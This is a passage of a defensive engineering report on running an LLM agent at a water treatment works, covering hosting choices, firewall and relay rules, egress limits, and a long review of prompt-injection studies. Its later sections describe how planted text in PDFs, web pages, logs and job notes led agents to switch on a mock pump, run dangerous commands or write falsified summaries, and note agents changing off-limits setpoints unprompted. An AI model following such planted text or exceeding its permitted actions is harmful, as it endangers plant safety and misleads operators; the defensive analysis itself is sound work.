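An edge device would probably run the agent program as well. With any other host, the agent program stays on its DMZ server.

### How far downloadable models trail

A plant can host a model itself only if it can get the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the most capable models in its tests have consistently been closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer.

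On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of AI models, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is longer on some tasks. In AISI's cyber tests, two recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven for working out furniture assembly from photographs. Public tests may also understate the lag, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

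These figures describe the strongest open-weight models, which can be far too large for a water works. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) gives the size of one such model as 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights alone would take up 1.4 terabytes and require 15 accelerator cards with 96 gigabytes each. A model with 35 billion parameters needs 17.5 gigabytes and fits on one card, and the nine-billion-parameter model that Rockwell Automation announced needs 4.5 gigabytes.

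The table gives some of Epoch AI's scores from May 2026.

| Model | Release | Score | Where the works could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.2 | Only at a provider |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | At a provider, or on a very large server |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, 35 billion parameters | February 2026 | 144.9 | On one server, if the download matches the hosted version tested |
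| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.7 | Only at a provider |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 140.8 | On one server |

Differences of a few points mean little, because Epoch AI's range for Qwen 3.5 Flash runs from 141 to 151. Still, a model small enough for one server scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, which had the highest success rate in the reactor tests described earlier. This agrees with Epoch's August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

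None of these tests measures how well a model can explain a drop in a chlorine reading. That job involves reading a few trends and a maintenance log, so a model that is a year behind may do it well enough. The works can find out by testing models on past alarms with known causes.

Context length also matters on small hardware. The largest request in the earlier example was 278 kilobytes, probably more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), and a single card could take a long time to process it. Sending five-minute averages would help too.

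### What a private endpoint changes

With a private endpoint, the model still runs in a provider's data centre, but requests reach it without crossing the public internet. AWS offers this for Bedrock, its service for running models, by giving customers an address for Bedrock inside their private AWS network. Machines in that network can then use Bedrock without internet access. In February, AWS (2026) extended the option to the Bedrock addresses that accept requests in OpenAI's format, in regions that include London and Frankfurt.

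The DMZ at the works is outside Amazon's cloud, so the works would need an encrypted tunnel or a leased line to connect the site to its private network in that cloud. A tunnel over the internet would fail whenever the site's internet line did. A leased line would remove that dependence, but the cloud region could still go down.

OpenAI's *Private Link* describes a similar service that works only from Microsoft's Azure cloud and that customers have to request from OpenAI. The service changes only the network path. OpenAI still decrypts the plant's data to run the model, and the model's replies still enter the plant, so a private endpoint solves neither of the main problems with outside calls.

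A request to the address labelled Spain Central can go to a data centre elsewhere in the EU, which matters to a company that has promised to keep its data in one country. The service also does not switch regions automatically when one fails. The customer has to set up automatic switching and, according to OpenAI, should test it by simulating a regional failure.

A private endpoint makes the firewall rule narrower because the destination is an address that belongs to the customer. But the default policy on an AWS endpoint allows full access to Bedrock, so someone on the network with another AWS account's credentials could send plant data to that account. The customer can prevent this with a custom policy that names the permitted accounts, actions and models.

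### Running the model on site

A model that runs on site keeps the data within the company and works without the internet. It also stays the same until somebody replaces it, which suits a plant better than a model that changes on the provider's schedule.

The drawback is maintenance, because somebody at the works would have to patch the operating system, the card's drivers and the software that runs the model. CISA tells owners to consider whether they can maintain an AI system, including any extra hardware and security equipment it needs.

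Operators may also be getting less time to patch. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox isn't plant software, but much model-serving software is also open source, so attackers can read its fixes as soon as developers publish them. Operators can at least patch a model server in the DMZ without waiting for a plant outage, because the works can treat water while the server is down.

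A powerful model on site could also help an intruder. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. Strict outbound rules stop malicious software in a plant from calling an outside model, but it might still be able to call one inside the plant. The model server should therefore have its own segment and accept connections only from the agent program.

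Resistance to prompt injection depends more on the model than on the host. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attackers in a public competition succeeded in 0.5 to 8.5 percent of attempts, depending on the model, and that model family and training mattered more than general capability. A plant that hosts its own model has fewer families to choose from. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier release in the GLM series, appeared potentially more robust to such attacks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested.

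An edge device has the same advantages for data and internet access, but it has less memory and would probably run a weaker model. The works would also have to update each device separately, and a device at level 2 would need a new conduit to read the maintenance notes. An edge device would make more sense at a remote pumping station with an unreliable connection to the main site.

### The choice at the works

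| | Public API | Private endpoint | Server on site | Edge device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Newest closed models | Whichever models the service offers | Up to about a year behind on one server | Probably further behind |
| Who receives plant data | The provider | The provider | The water company | The water company |
| Needs the internet | Yes | Yes, unless the site has a leased line | No | No |
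| Extra hardware | A relay | A relay and a tunnel or leased line | A server with at least one accelerator card | A device with spare memory |
| Who updates the model | The provider | The provider | The works | The works or the equipment vendor |
| Resistance to injection | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model, with fewer to choose from | Depends on the model, with the fewest to choose from |

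The works chooses the public API and builds a relay for it. The agent reads data about one process and can't write to SCADA, so the exposure is limited. Nobody on the staff has run a model server, and a badly maintained one in the DMZ might be riskier than a well-guarded connection to a provider. A private endpoint would mean setting up and securing a cloud network for a fairly small benefit.

The choice is close, so the engineers plan to test the hosted model and an open-weight model on a borrowed server, using 50 past alarms with known causes. If the open-weight model explains about as many correctly, the main reason for the outside connection no longer holds, and the works should budget for a server and someone to look after it. A company that considers its data too sensitive for any provider should start with the server on site.

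### The firewall rules

The relay runs on its own server in a DMZ segment separate from the agent server. If they shared a machine, an intruder who took over the agent program could also change the relay's rules.

The rules follow IEC 62443-3-3, the part of the series that sets requirements for whole systems. From security level 2 upwards, requirement SR 5.2 requires zone boundaries to deny all traffic by default and allow only listed exceptions. The agent's zone has security level 3 for restricted data flow, so the works must also be able to cut all traffic across the boundary, and the boundary must block traffic if its own protection fails.

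| Rule | From | To | Port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarm forwarder, level 3 | Agent server | 443 | Allow |
| 2 | Operators' browser station, level 3 | Agent server | 443 | Allow |
| 3 | Agent server | Historian tool server, DMZ | 443 | Allow |
| 4 | Agent server | Maintenance tool server, level 4 | 443 | Allow |
| 5 | Agent server | Relay | 443 | Allow |
| 6 | Relay | The provider's API address | 443 | Allow |
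| 7 | Relay | Company name server | 53 | Allow |
| 8 | Agent server and relay | Log store, level 4 | 6514 | Allow |
| 9 | Agent server and relay | Update server, DMZ | 443 | Allow |
| 10 | Jump host, DMZ | Agent server and relay | 3389 | Allow during booked sessions only |
| 11 | Anything else to or from the agent server or relay | | Any | Block and record |

Port 443 carries HTTPS, 53 carries name lookups, 6514 carries encrypted logs and 3389 carries remote desktop. The engineers enter rule 11 first and then add the exceptions one at a time, so a forgotten exception leaves a connection blocked. Agents crossed network restrictions in tests in 2026, so the works enforces the limit in the network instead of relying on the agent's instructions.

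No rule lets the agent server open a connection to level 3 or below, because the write tool is still off.

The agent server also has no access to a name server. It no longer calls the provider directly, so it needs only the relay's address, which the engineers store in its settings. This prevents an intruder on the agent server from sending data out through lookups. For example, a lookup of "pump3-password.example.com" would carry the password to whoever runs example.com. The relay still makes lookups, so the company name server answers it only for the provider's name.

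Rule 6 names the provider's address, and the company's internet firewall needs the same rule. The IP addresses behind a domain name can change, so the firewall should be able to match the name itself. NCSC suggests a firewall that can inspect the content of traffic as well as its addresses, and prefers boundary equipment that staff can update and replace without disturbing the plant.

Rule 4 could give the agent a second route to the internet. If the maintenance tool server can open web links in the notes, the agent can use it to bypass the relay. That server should therefore have no internet access either.

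### What the relay checks

The firewall can limit the relay to one destination but can't control which functions the relay uses there. The functions OpenAI lists for its private addresses include file uploads, batches of stored requests, and audio, any of which could carry plant data out. The relay handles each request as follows.

1. It checks the agent server's certificate and refuses any other machine.
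2. It allows only the function that sends a context to a model and returns a reply.
3. It compares the model's name and the list of tools with the approved ones, and refuses provider-run tools such as web search.
4. It inspects the text.
5. It removes any account key in the request and inserts the company's own.
6. It adds the size of the request to the day's total and refuses the request if the total would exceed the limit.
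7. It forwards the request, checks any tool calls in the reply against the permitted tags and time ranges, and records both messages.

Much of the text never changes, which makes it easier to inspect. The instructions and tool descriptions are the same in every request, so the relay can compare them with an approved copy. If an engineer edits the instructions outside the management-of-change process, the agent stops working until somebody approves the edit. Readings have a fixed format, which the relay can also check.

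The maintenance notes and the model's earlier replies are free text, so checks on them are less reliable. The relay can search for passwords, account keys, network addresses and staff phone numbers. An intruder could disguise data by encoding it, so NCSC recommends decoding such content and checking the result. The relay can also refuse long encoded blocks, which the agent has no reason to send. Someone who rewrites a network diagram as ordinary sentences would probably still get past these checks. The checks mostly catch accidents, such as a technician typing a password into a job note.

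The relay's log is useful because the agent program can't edit it. If the two logs differ, somebody has probably tampered with the agent server.

The works doesn't have to write all of this from scratch. Anthropic offers a self-hosted gateway for its own applications, and Microsoft describes a design that uses private connections and puts a gateway in front of OpenAI models on Azure. Neither comes configured for the tags the works uses, so the engineers would have to write the checks on tool calls and readings. The relay also needs to be updated promptly, because NCSC says owners should not use obsolete products to implement security controls.

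### Holding the agent to one account

Anthropic is not the only company that lets a customer's proxy restrict accounts with a header.

| Service | Header | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and the Anthropic API | `anthropic-allowed-org-ids` | Web and desktop use, API keys and sign-in tokens |
| Claude for Government | `Anthropic-Allowed-Tenant-Ids` | Traffic to that service |
| ChatGPT | `ChatGPT-Allowed-Workspace-Id` | Workspaces on chatgpt.com |
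| Microsoft 365, including Copilot | `sec-Restrict-Tenant-Access-Policy` | Accounts outside the company's domain |

Anthropic's header, which lists the permitted organisations, suits an agent because it covers API keys. Anthropic tells customers to set the proxy to overwrite the header on every request rather than add it only when it is missing. Otherwise, an intruder on the agent server could write a header that permits their own organisation, and the proxy would pass it on. A request from an account that is not on the list gets error 403. The relay should report each of these errors because the agent has no reason to cause any.

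The works also has to use the right header for its service. Anthropic's government service uses a different header name from its commercial one. The source for the Microsoft header is documentation by Trend Micro, a security vendor whose product can insert it.

OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* tells customers to apply its header only to requests for chatgpt.com. An agent program calls OpenAI's API at a different address, so the header has no effect on its requests. The works can solve this for any provider by keeping the account key on the relay, as in step 5 above. The agent server then never holds a key, and the relay replaces any other key that an intruder puts in a request.

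OpenAI's *IP allowlist* describes a setting that restricts an organisation's API keys to a list of up to 50 internet addresses or ranges. If the plant lists only its own public address, a thief who copies the key can't use it from elsewhere, but somebody inside the plant can still send data to a different account.

A project's own list overrides the organisation's, so a test project with a broad list leaves its keys usable from outside. A customer who moves to Private Link has to give up the list, because OpenAI doesn't support the two together.

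The company can also use the headers to limit unapproved assistants on engineers' laptops. If the office proxy inserts them, staff can reach ChatGPT only through the company's workspace. OpenAI warns that its desktop and mobile apps will reject the proxy's certificate unless the company installs its own certificate on each device. The company also has to separately block the use of ChatGPT without signing in.

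### How much data may leave each day

The relay's daily limit should be a little above what the agent needs and far below what a thief would want. The starting point is the total amount of data the plant produces. A reading takes about 20 bytes in compact form: eight for the time, eight for the value and four for the tag's number. The works has 4,000 tags and copies each one to the DMZ every minute, so a day's readings come to:

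4,000 tags × 1,440 minutes × 20 bytes = 115.2 megabytes

If the works instead summarised the 200 most useful tags once an hour, a day would come to:

200 tags × 24 hours × 20 bytes = 96 kilobytes

That is 1,200 times less. Adding the lowest and highest value in each hour would raise it to about 173 kilobytes.

The agent's actual traffic falls between these figures. Explaining an alarm takes about 55 kilobytes with five-minute averages, lows and highs. The engineers expect no more than 20 alarms a day, or 1.1 megabytes. Hourly dose proposals, at about 20 kilobytes each, add half a megabyte a day. The engineers set the limit at 5 megabytes, roughly three times the traffic of a busy day.

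The plant's full readings come to 4.8 megabytes an hour, so the limit allows about one hour's worth a day. Five years of readings would fill 210 gigabytes and take 115 years to send through the relay, or more than eleven years if a thief compressed them to a tenth of their size.

A network diagram, a PLC program and a full list of alarm settings might all fit in one day's allowance, so the works protects these mainly by giving the agent no tool that can read them.

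The limit could also cut off the agent when operators need it most, because a serious fault can set off hundreds of alarms. The relay therefore reserves 2 megabytes for questions operators ask from the browser station, and the agent explains only the first alarm in a group. When the allowance runs out, the relay rejects further requests and shows the operator the reason. Raising the limit requires a formal change, so nobody can do it in a hurry at night.

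### When data can only leave

The plant's management or a regulator might require that nothing enter the plant network from outside. A relay can't meet that requirement, because it has to let the model's answers back in. The design for this case sends data out by one-way transfer and runs the whole agent outside the network.

1. The historian at level 3 sends selected readings and the alarm list through a data diode.
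2. A program on the far side writes them to a copy of the historian on the office network.
3. The agent program, on an office server, reads the copy and the maintenance notes.
4. It calls the model through a relay on the office network, which makes the same checks as before.
5. The explanation appears on an office PC in the control room.

According to NCSC, the simplest one-way flow can use UDP, a protocol that can send data without waiting for a response, and firewall rules that block anything coming back. A firewall rule can be wrong, so NCSC suggests considering hardware such as a diode where the threat or risk is high.

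Nothing can come back through a diode, so the historian gets no confirmation that a reading arrived. The sending program should number its messages and send each batch twice, and the receiving program should raise an alert when numbers are missing or the messages stop. Without that alert, a failed link could be mistaken for a quiet plant, and the agent would explain a new alarm using old data.

The engineers also have to decide in advance what to export, since the agent can't request more. Sending 115 megabytes a day takes only about 1.3 kilobytes a second, so confidentiality is a better reason than capacity to send less. With only hourly summaries, though, the agent couldn't explain an alarm that began ten minutes ago. The works could export minute-by-minute readings for the 40 chlorine tags and hourly summaries for the 200 most useful tags, which comes to about 1.25 megabytes a day. If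 the agent needed another tag, an engineer would have to add it from inside the plant, through the same process as any other change.

With this design, the agent could keep explaining alarms during an attack, after the works had cut its other outside connections. NCSC says that a plant may be able to keep hardware-enforced one-way links running while it isolates everything else. The diode does not keep the exported data secret, however, so the relay on the office network still has to enforce the company's account and the daily limit.

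## How plant data can carry instructions to the agent

The relay at the plant can't distinguish a sentence in a maintenance note that records a finished job from one meant to steer the model. A data diode doesn't block such sentences either, because it passes all outbound data. The risk to a plant from prompt injection therefore depends on who can write the text an agent reads and how often models follow instructions planted in it.

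### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

The model receives the engineers' instructions and the plant's data as a single sequence of tokens. *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, by the OT-security blogger veganmosfet, prints the exact text that a locally run model received after a user asked for a list of the data points in a mock SCADA system. The standing instructions come first, followed by the tool descriptions, the user's question, and then four tag names and their values as plain text.

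Markers divide the text into turns and label each with a speaker. That model's format has no separate turn for tools, so the tag data arrived in a turn labelled as the user's, with an inner marker showing that a tool had supplied it.

The markers are just text in the same sequence. Developers train models to give an engineer's instructions more weight than a tool's results, and this works most of the time. But the model calculates each new token from everything before it, so a sentence in the data can always influence the reply. *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a post by the security services company LevelBlue, points out that databases had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into form fields and the database ran them. Programmers can now prevent this by sending the command and the values to the database separately, but a language model has no separate input for values.

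*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch of authority. Someone who writes a web page or a record has no right to direct the agent, but their text affects what it does. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), a study of MCP designs, adds that MCP agents often treat retrieved content as authoritative. An injected instruction can then change which tools the agent uses, or their order, without breaking an access rule. The contractor's note in the earlier example changed the chlorine dose in this way.

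Better markers would not solve the whole problem, because staff want the agent to act on what it reads. If a technician writes that the analyser will read low until Friday, the agent should take that into account when it explains Wednesday's alarm. An intruder using the technician's account could write the same sentence as an attack, and the agent could not detect the attack from the wording.

Even text that nobody has tampered with may lead an agent to exceed its limits. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports 14 live runs, none involving an attack, in which agents adjusted setpoints on equipment that controls air temperature and humidity. A safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Eleven of the refused commands tried to change the chilled-water setpoint, which was off limits in that run even though the plant's own knowledge text advises adjusting it.

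### Who can write the plant's text

More people write the text in a plant's data than its network drawing suggests. The table lists the main text fields at the works and how somebody else could write in them.

| Text field | Who normally writes it | How somebody else could |
|---|---|---|
| Tag names and descriptions | Control engineers, and the contractor that built the system | With an engineer's account, or in a spreadsheet that engineers import |
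| Alarm messages | Control engineers | With an engineer's account, or through a text value that the message copies in |
| Operator notes | Operators on shift | At an unlocked control-room screen |
| Work orders and job notes | Staff and contractors with office accounts | With one stolen office password |
| Program comments and project names | Engineers who program the PLCs | By loading an altered program into a PLC |
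| Device names | Technicians, at installation | From the same network segment, if the device accepts a new name without a password |
| Vendor manuals | The vendor | By sending a PDF that looks like a manual |
| Login records | The computer, which copies the name that someone typed | By trying to log in, without an account |

The agent at the works reads tag names and descriptions, alarm messages and job notes. A security assistant, for example, would instead read login records, and the engineer's coding assistant would read program comments.

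Job notes are the easiest field for an outsider to reach, since every contractor with an office account can write them. Some companies also copy customer reports into work orders. If the water company did that, anyone who used its website to complain about cloudy water could write text that the agent would read.

Tag descriptions seem much safer, but an attacker who can't change a setpoint may still be able to edit one. Often, anyone who can edit descriptions can also change setpoints, and so would have no reason to plant instructions for the agent. But contractors may fill in the descriptions on a spreadsheet without ever logging in to SCADA, and some historians let office staff edit the historian's own copy. A changed description also raises no alarm, so it could stay in place long after the company has closed the account used to write it.

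Text can also reach the agent from the controllers. Process Online's *The Evil PLC* describes how Claroty, an industrial security company, used a hacked PLC to attack the engineer who connected to it. When an engineering workstation reads a PLC, it collects the program, project and program names, and symbol data. Claroty exploited flaws in the workstation software and did not test language models, but an assistant on that workstation could read the same fields. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker could get the engineer to connect by causing a fault on the PLC. It would be even easier to get a plant agent to connect if it starts work whenever an alarm sounds.

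Attackers have already altered PLC project files. swIDch's *CISA and FBI Warn That Malware-Free Cyber Attacks Are Hijacking PLCs*, a vendor's summary of a US advisory updated in July 2026, says that attackers with stolen credentials copied project files, altered them and loaded them back using the vendors' own engineering software. The attackers wanted to disable shutdown and alarm logic. They could also have added a comment with instructions for an AI assistant while altering the files.

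Login records are unusual because a failed login attempt is enough to write text in them. LevelBlue tried this on a Windows machine. The documentation limited user names to 20 characters, but the security log recorded 120 characters in the user name field and another 120 in the domain field, enough for several sentences. Microsoft told LevelBlue that the issue did not meet its threshold for an immediate fix.

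A person reading a manual may not see all the text the model will process. *Generative AI Models* (2024), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, warns that attackers can hide text in characters that a model processes but a screen doesn't display. White text on a white page has the same effect. Before the plant adds a manual to the agent's library, an engineer should extract and read its plain text.

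### What numbers can and cannot do

Most of the plant's 4,000 tags hold numbers or on/off states, such as a chlorine reading of 0.42 or the state of a pump. An attacker who tampers with a sensor can't put a sentence in one of these values, so the agent can read them without much risk of prompt injection.

Plant data can carry instructions to the agent if values reach the model as text. Some tags hold text, such as a batch name, and OPC UA can supply a display name and a description alongside each value. The historian tool server should therefore convert every value to a number, reject any it can't convert, and label the rest using its own approved list of tag names.

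Designs that give the agent plant data as numbers often still give it text from other sources. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) describes a water-treatment agent that receives predicted tank levels, estimated times to failure and recent trends as formatted numbers. It can propose only how much to drain and for how long. But the agent program also gives the model passages from the manual of SWaT, a water-treatment test plant, to tell it which actuators it may use and which actions to avoid, so anyone who could edit the manual could change those rules.

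False numbers can still mislead an agent. Suppose the chlorine at the tank outlet is really 0.5 milligrams per litre, and an intruder forges a reading of 0.3. The agent proposes a higher dose, and so does the simple formula that the plant runs alongside it, because both use the forged reading. The operator sees two figures that agree and has less reason to doubt either. In the attack that swIDch describes, the operators' displays also kept showing a normal status.

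The comparison with the formula works better against injected text. A planted sentence could change the agent's proposal, but the formula doesn't use text, so the two figures would differ. Explanations have no such check, so the works relies on its rule that a low-chlorine alarm counts as real until a second measurement shows otherwise.

### Why a one-way transfer lets the text through

Nothing can enter the plant through a data diode, but planted text can reach the agent by another route. Engineers sometimes overlook this and assume the diode protects the agent from injection. In the works' one-way design, the text would travel as follows.

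1. Somebody with a stolen engineer's account adds a sentence to an alarm message at level 3.
2. The alarm sounds, and the sending program passes the message through the diode with the chlorine readings.
3. The receiving program checks the message numbers, finds nothing missing and stores the alarm on the office network.
4. The agent program adds the alarm to the context and sends it to the model.
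5. The planted sentence shapes the explanation, which appears on the office PC in the control room.

The diode carries the sentence unchanged, just as it carries the readings. The sending program sends each batch twice to make sure it arrives. The attacker needs no return connection. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker only has to place content where the agent will read it, such as in a document, an email or a database record.

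The maintenance system and the agent are both on the office network, so the job notes don't cross the diode. A contractor's note therefore reaches the model as easily in the one-way design as it did in the DMZ.

The diode still limits the consequences, because a misled agent outside the plant can affect the chlorine pump only through a person. The sending program could also leave out most of the text and send each alarm's number, tag number and value, and the agent program could then look up the message in an approved table on the far side. That way, a sentence planted in the alarm system at level 3 would not cross the diode.

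### Two experiments on a mock SCADA system

The closest published tests to a plant agent are in veganmosfet's *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (July 2025). Veganmosfet connected Claude Desktop, running Claude Sonnet 4, to an imitation of Siemens's WinCC SCADA software through an open-source MCP server that could read and write tags.

In the scenario, an engineer used one assistant for both SCADA work and email. The engineer received a PDF that looked like an ordinary request for a salary review but contained a hidden, encoded instruction, and asked the assistant only to summarise it. The model wrote a normal summary and also called the write tool to switch on a pump. Claude Desktop would usually have asked the engineer first, but the engineer had earlier chosen "always accept" for that kind of request, so the change went through without confirmation.

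The post also describes damaged machines and a disrupted factory, but that part is a story. The experiment changed one value in a mock-up.

The second experiment, in November 2025, tested six models with a small agent written by veganmosfet. The agent could fetch web pages, read files, and read and write the data points of another mock SCADA system. Its standing instructions were to prefer read-only actions unless the user asked otherwise, and the write tool's description included a warning that the tool controlled real equipment. The user asked the agent to fetch or summarise a web page that contained invisible text.

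| Model | What it took to make the agent switch on the pump |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | The first planted text |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | The same text |
| gpt-oss-120b | The same text |
| MiniMax-M2 | The same text |
| GPT-4o | A different, more elaborate text |
| GPT-5 | The most effort, because it refused to write without explicit permission until the text avoided the usual wording |

Whichever of the six models it used, the agent eventually switched on the pump despite the standing instructions and the warning, although these may have made the larger models harder to mislead.

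The experiments show that this kind of attack is possible, but not how likely it is. The posts give no success rates or counts of failed attempts. The author also had advantages an outsider would lack, including the exact name of the pump tag, a full view of the agent's traffic and unlimited chances to rewrite the text. The November agent had no approval step, and the July user had switched off the one that existed, so neither test shows how often a careful operator would approve a planted command.

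The text also arrived in a PDF and a web page, never in a tag or an alarm. The agent at the works doesn't read email attachments or the web, so these tests apply more directly to the coding assistant on the engineer's laptop.

### Tests that used logs

Other researchers have hidden text in logs, which are closer to what a plant agent reads. Like an alarm, a log entry comes from a machine, follows a fixed format and may include words that a person supplied. However, the researchers tested assistants for computer systems, not for plants.

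*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on agents that investigate faults in web applications. The attacker, who needs no account, uses an automatic tool to send malformed requests to the public website, which records the attacker's text in its error logs. The errors also set off an alert, which starts the agent. The agent reads the logs, finds a plausible but false explanation for the errors and a suggested repair, and recommends that repair.

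The repair would weaken the system, for example by replacing a program with an older version that has a known security hole. Pasquini and colleagues tested two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), two applications and three harmful repairs. They ran each combination five times, and the attack succeeded in 89.2 percent of the 120 trials. The 2026 conference version added a third application and reported a 90 percent success rate over 180 trials.

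Ten standard injection phrases, tried on one of the easiest targets, never succeeded, and the agent often identified them as malicious. The false explanations worked because they fitted the task the agent was already doing, so it did not need to disobey its instructions. Two commercial-grade detectors missed all of the false explanations, and a third missed 85 percent.

A plant can't assume that a data field is safe because it is short or awkwardly formatted. One application, for hotel bookings, logged only the web addresses of requests, which distorted the planted text. The attack still succeeded 82 percent of the time according to the conference paper's chart, or 78 percent according to its count of 13 failures in 60 trials.

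The agents also added true details to the false explanation, such as the server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied. At the works, a misled agent could do the same with real pump speeds and chlorine readings. An operator who checked those figures against the SCADA screen would find them correct and might trust the rest of the explanation.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether agents would run commands planted in cloud-computing logs. The agents could read the logs and issue commands, which the test program intercepted before they ran. Each of eight models faced 32 planted texts five times, for 160 trials per model. In the table, "dangerous" covers commands such as those that change access rights or read passwords.

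| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs | Ran the planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
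| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The planted text affected Sonnet 4.6, even though the model looks immune in the first column. It ran other dangerous commands in 19.4 percent of the trials and none on harmless logs. Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on logs with planted text, so its second figure is hard to interpret. The harmless logs included reports of completed repairs, and some models may have repeated the steps.

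Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the planted text in 115 of its 160 trials, but still ran a dangerous command in 31. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the obviously malicious part of a planted command and ran the rest.

The last column is encouraging for the works, where the agent explains alarms and proposes doses but does not carry them out. Telling a model only to report its findings reduced exact execution to below 2 percent for every model except Llama. But the test did not measure whether the reports were accurate, and a false report is the main risk at the works.

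Filters did little here too. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts when they were presented outside the log format. Amazon's filter does not inspect tool results at all. Shah works at Amazon but did the research independently. Shah sorted the commands with untested pattern rules, so the smaller differences between models should be treated with caution.

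### When the agent only writes summaries

The test closest to the works' main job is in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), which studied a GPT-4o mini assistant that reads security logs and has no tools. The assistant labels events as harmless or malicious, summarises incidents or recommends a response. For each condition, the researchers generated 200 artificial log entries and planted text in the 120 that were malicious.

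Plain commands to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious event labelled harmless. False claims of authority did so in 68 percent of cases when the assistant had no defences. The assistant was most vulnerable when writing summaries, where text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a false conclusion succeeded in 96 percent of cases. In those cases the summary usually left out the attack or played it down, so a program that looked only for the word "harmless" would have missed almost all of these failures.

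The researchers then added defences in layers. They marked log fields as untrusted data and filtered out suspicious phrases, or else forced the output into a fixed form. Across all tasks and attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6 percent with no defences to 11.8 percent with the fixed form. Even with the fixed form, the attack that imitated the end of the log still spoiled 38 percent of summaries.

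LevelBlue obtained similar results in three smaller demonstrations, with logs dated August 2025. Text planted in a browser's user-agent string, a login name and a Windows login record made the assistants report a false source for an event. In the Windows case, the assistant named a payroll computer that had nothing to do with the failed login. LevelBlue removed the names of the models and gave no rates, so the demonstrations provide little evidence of how often this happens.

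At the works, an explanation that left out the slow pump would look as complete as a correct one. The operator would probably notice the omission only by checking the trends, a task the agent was supposed to spare them.

### Plant documents, and the tests that are missing

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) comes closest to using plant data. One of its six tasks was to write work orders from equipment sensor logs and technicians' notes. Planted text succeeded in 64.0 percent of trials on that task, close to the 65.1 percent average over all 3,000 trials. The average was 57.0 percent when the text was inside the source document, as it would be in a job note, and 73.2 percent when it came at the end of the prompt.

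On work orders, text that changed a fact succeeded 97 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for text that asked the model to leave something out. The team suggests that a correction looks like ordinary use. Plant staff often correct records, so a model has little reason to refuse a note that says an earlier value was wrong.

The rate also varied widely by model. Averaged over all tasks, it was 10.7 percent for Claude Sonnet, 55.8 percent for GPT-4o and between 83.8 and 89.7 percent for three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. The paper lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 among its models but reports results for Sonnet 5, so it's unclear which version had the 10.7 percent rate. Even Claude Sonnet accepted changed facts in 45 percent of trials.

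These results are a reason against running a small model on an edge device, though the three open-weight models are old and newer ones may do better. The documents were also artificial. The team scored each output by searching for tell-tale text, so a model that quoted the planted text in a warning might have counted as a failure.

Watson and colleagues write that earlier research had not examined injection into industrial documents like these. No published experiment appears to have planted text in a tag description, an alarm message or an OPC UA field and then measured what a plant agent did. Such an experiment would take fairly little work, because veganmosfet's mock SCADA already returns tag names to the model as plain text. Until then, the log studies are the best substitute, and a plant can test its own agent, as a later section describes.

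The studies also leave out the flagship models that developers released in the second half of 2026. The results above suggest that newer models resist injection better, so the rates for GPT-4o are probably higher than those for a current model. The plant should ask its provider for injection results on the exact model it uses, and whether the attackers in those tests could adapt their text. Pasquini and colleagues had no success with standard phrases but about 90 percent success with tailored explanations, so a low rate against a fixed list of phrases is weak evidence that a model resists injection.

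### What the rates mean for the works

None of these percentages is the chance that somebody will mislead the agent at the works. That chance depends on two things:

chance of a misled agent = chance that planted text reaches it × chance that the agent acts on the text

The experiments mostly measure the second factor. The first factor is high for a public website, where anyone can write an error into the log, and much lower for the plant's alarm messages, which only a few engineers can edit. For job notes it is in between, and it rises with each added contractor account.

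Repetition also matters. Suppose the chance that the agent acts on one planted note is 0.5 percent, the lowest rate in the public competition mentioned earlier. If the note mentions chlorine often enough to appear in every search, the agent might read it for each of 20 alarms a day, or 100 times in five days. If each reading were an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

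1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39 percent

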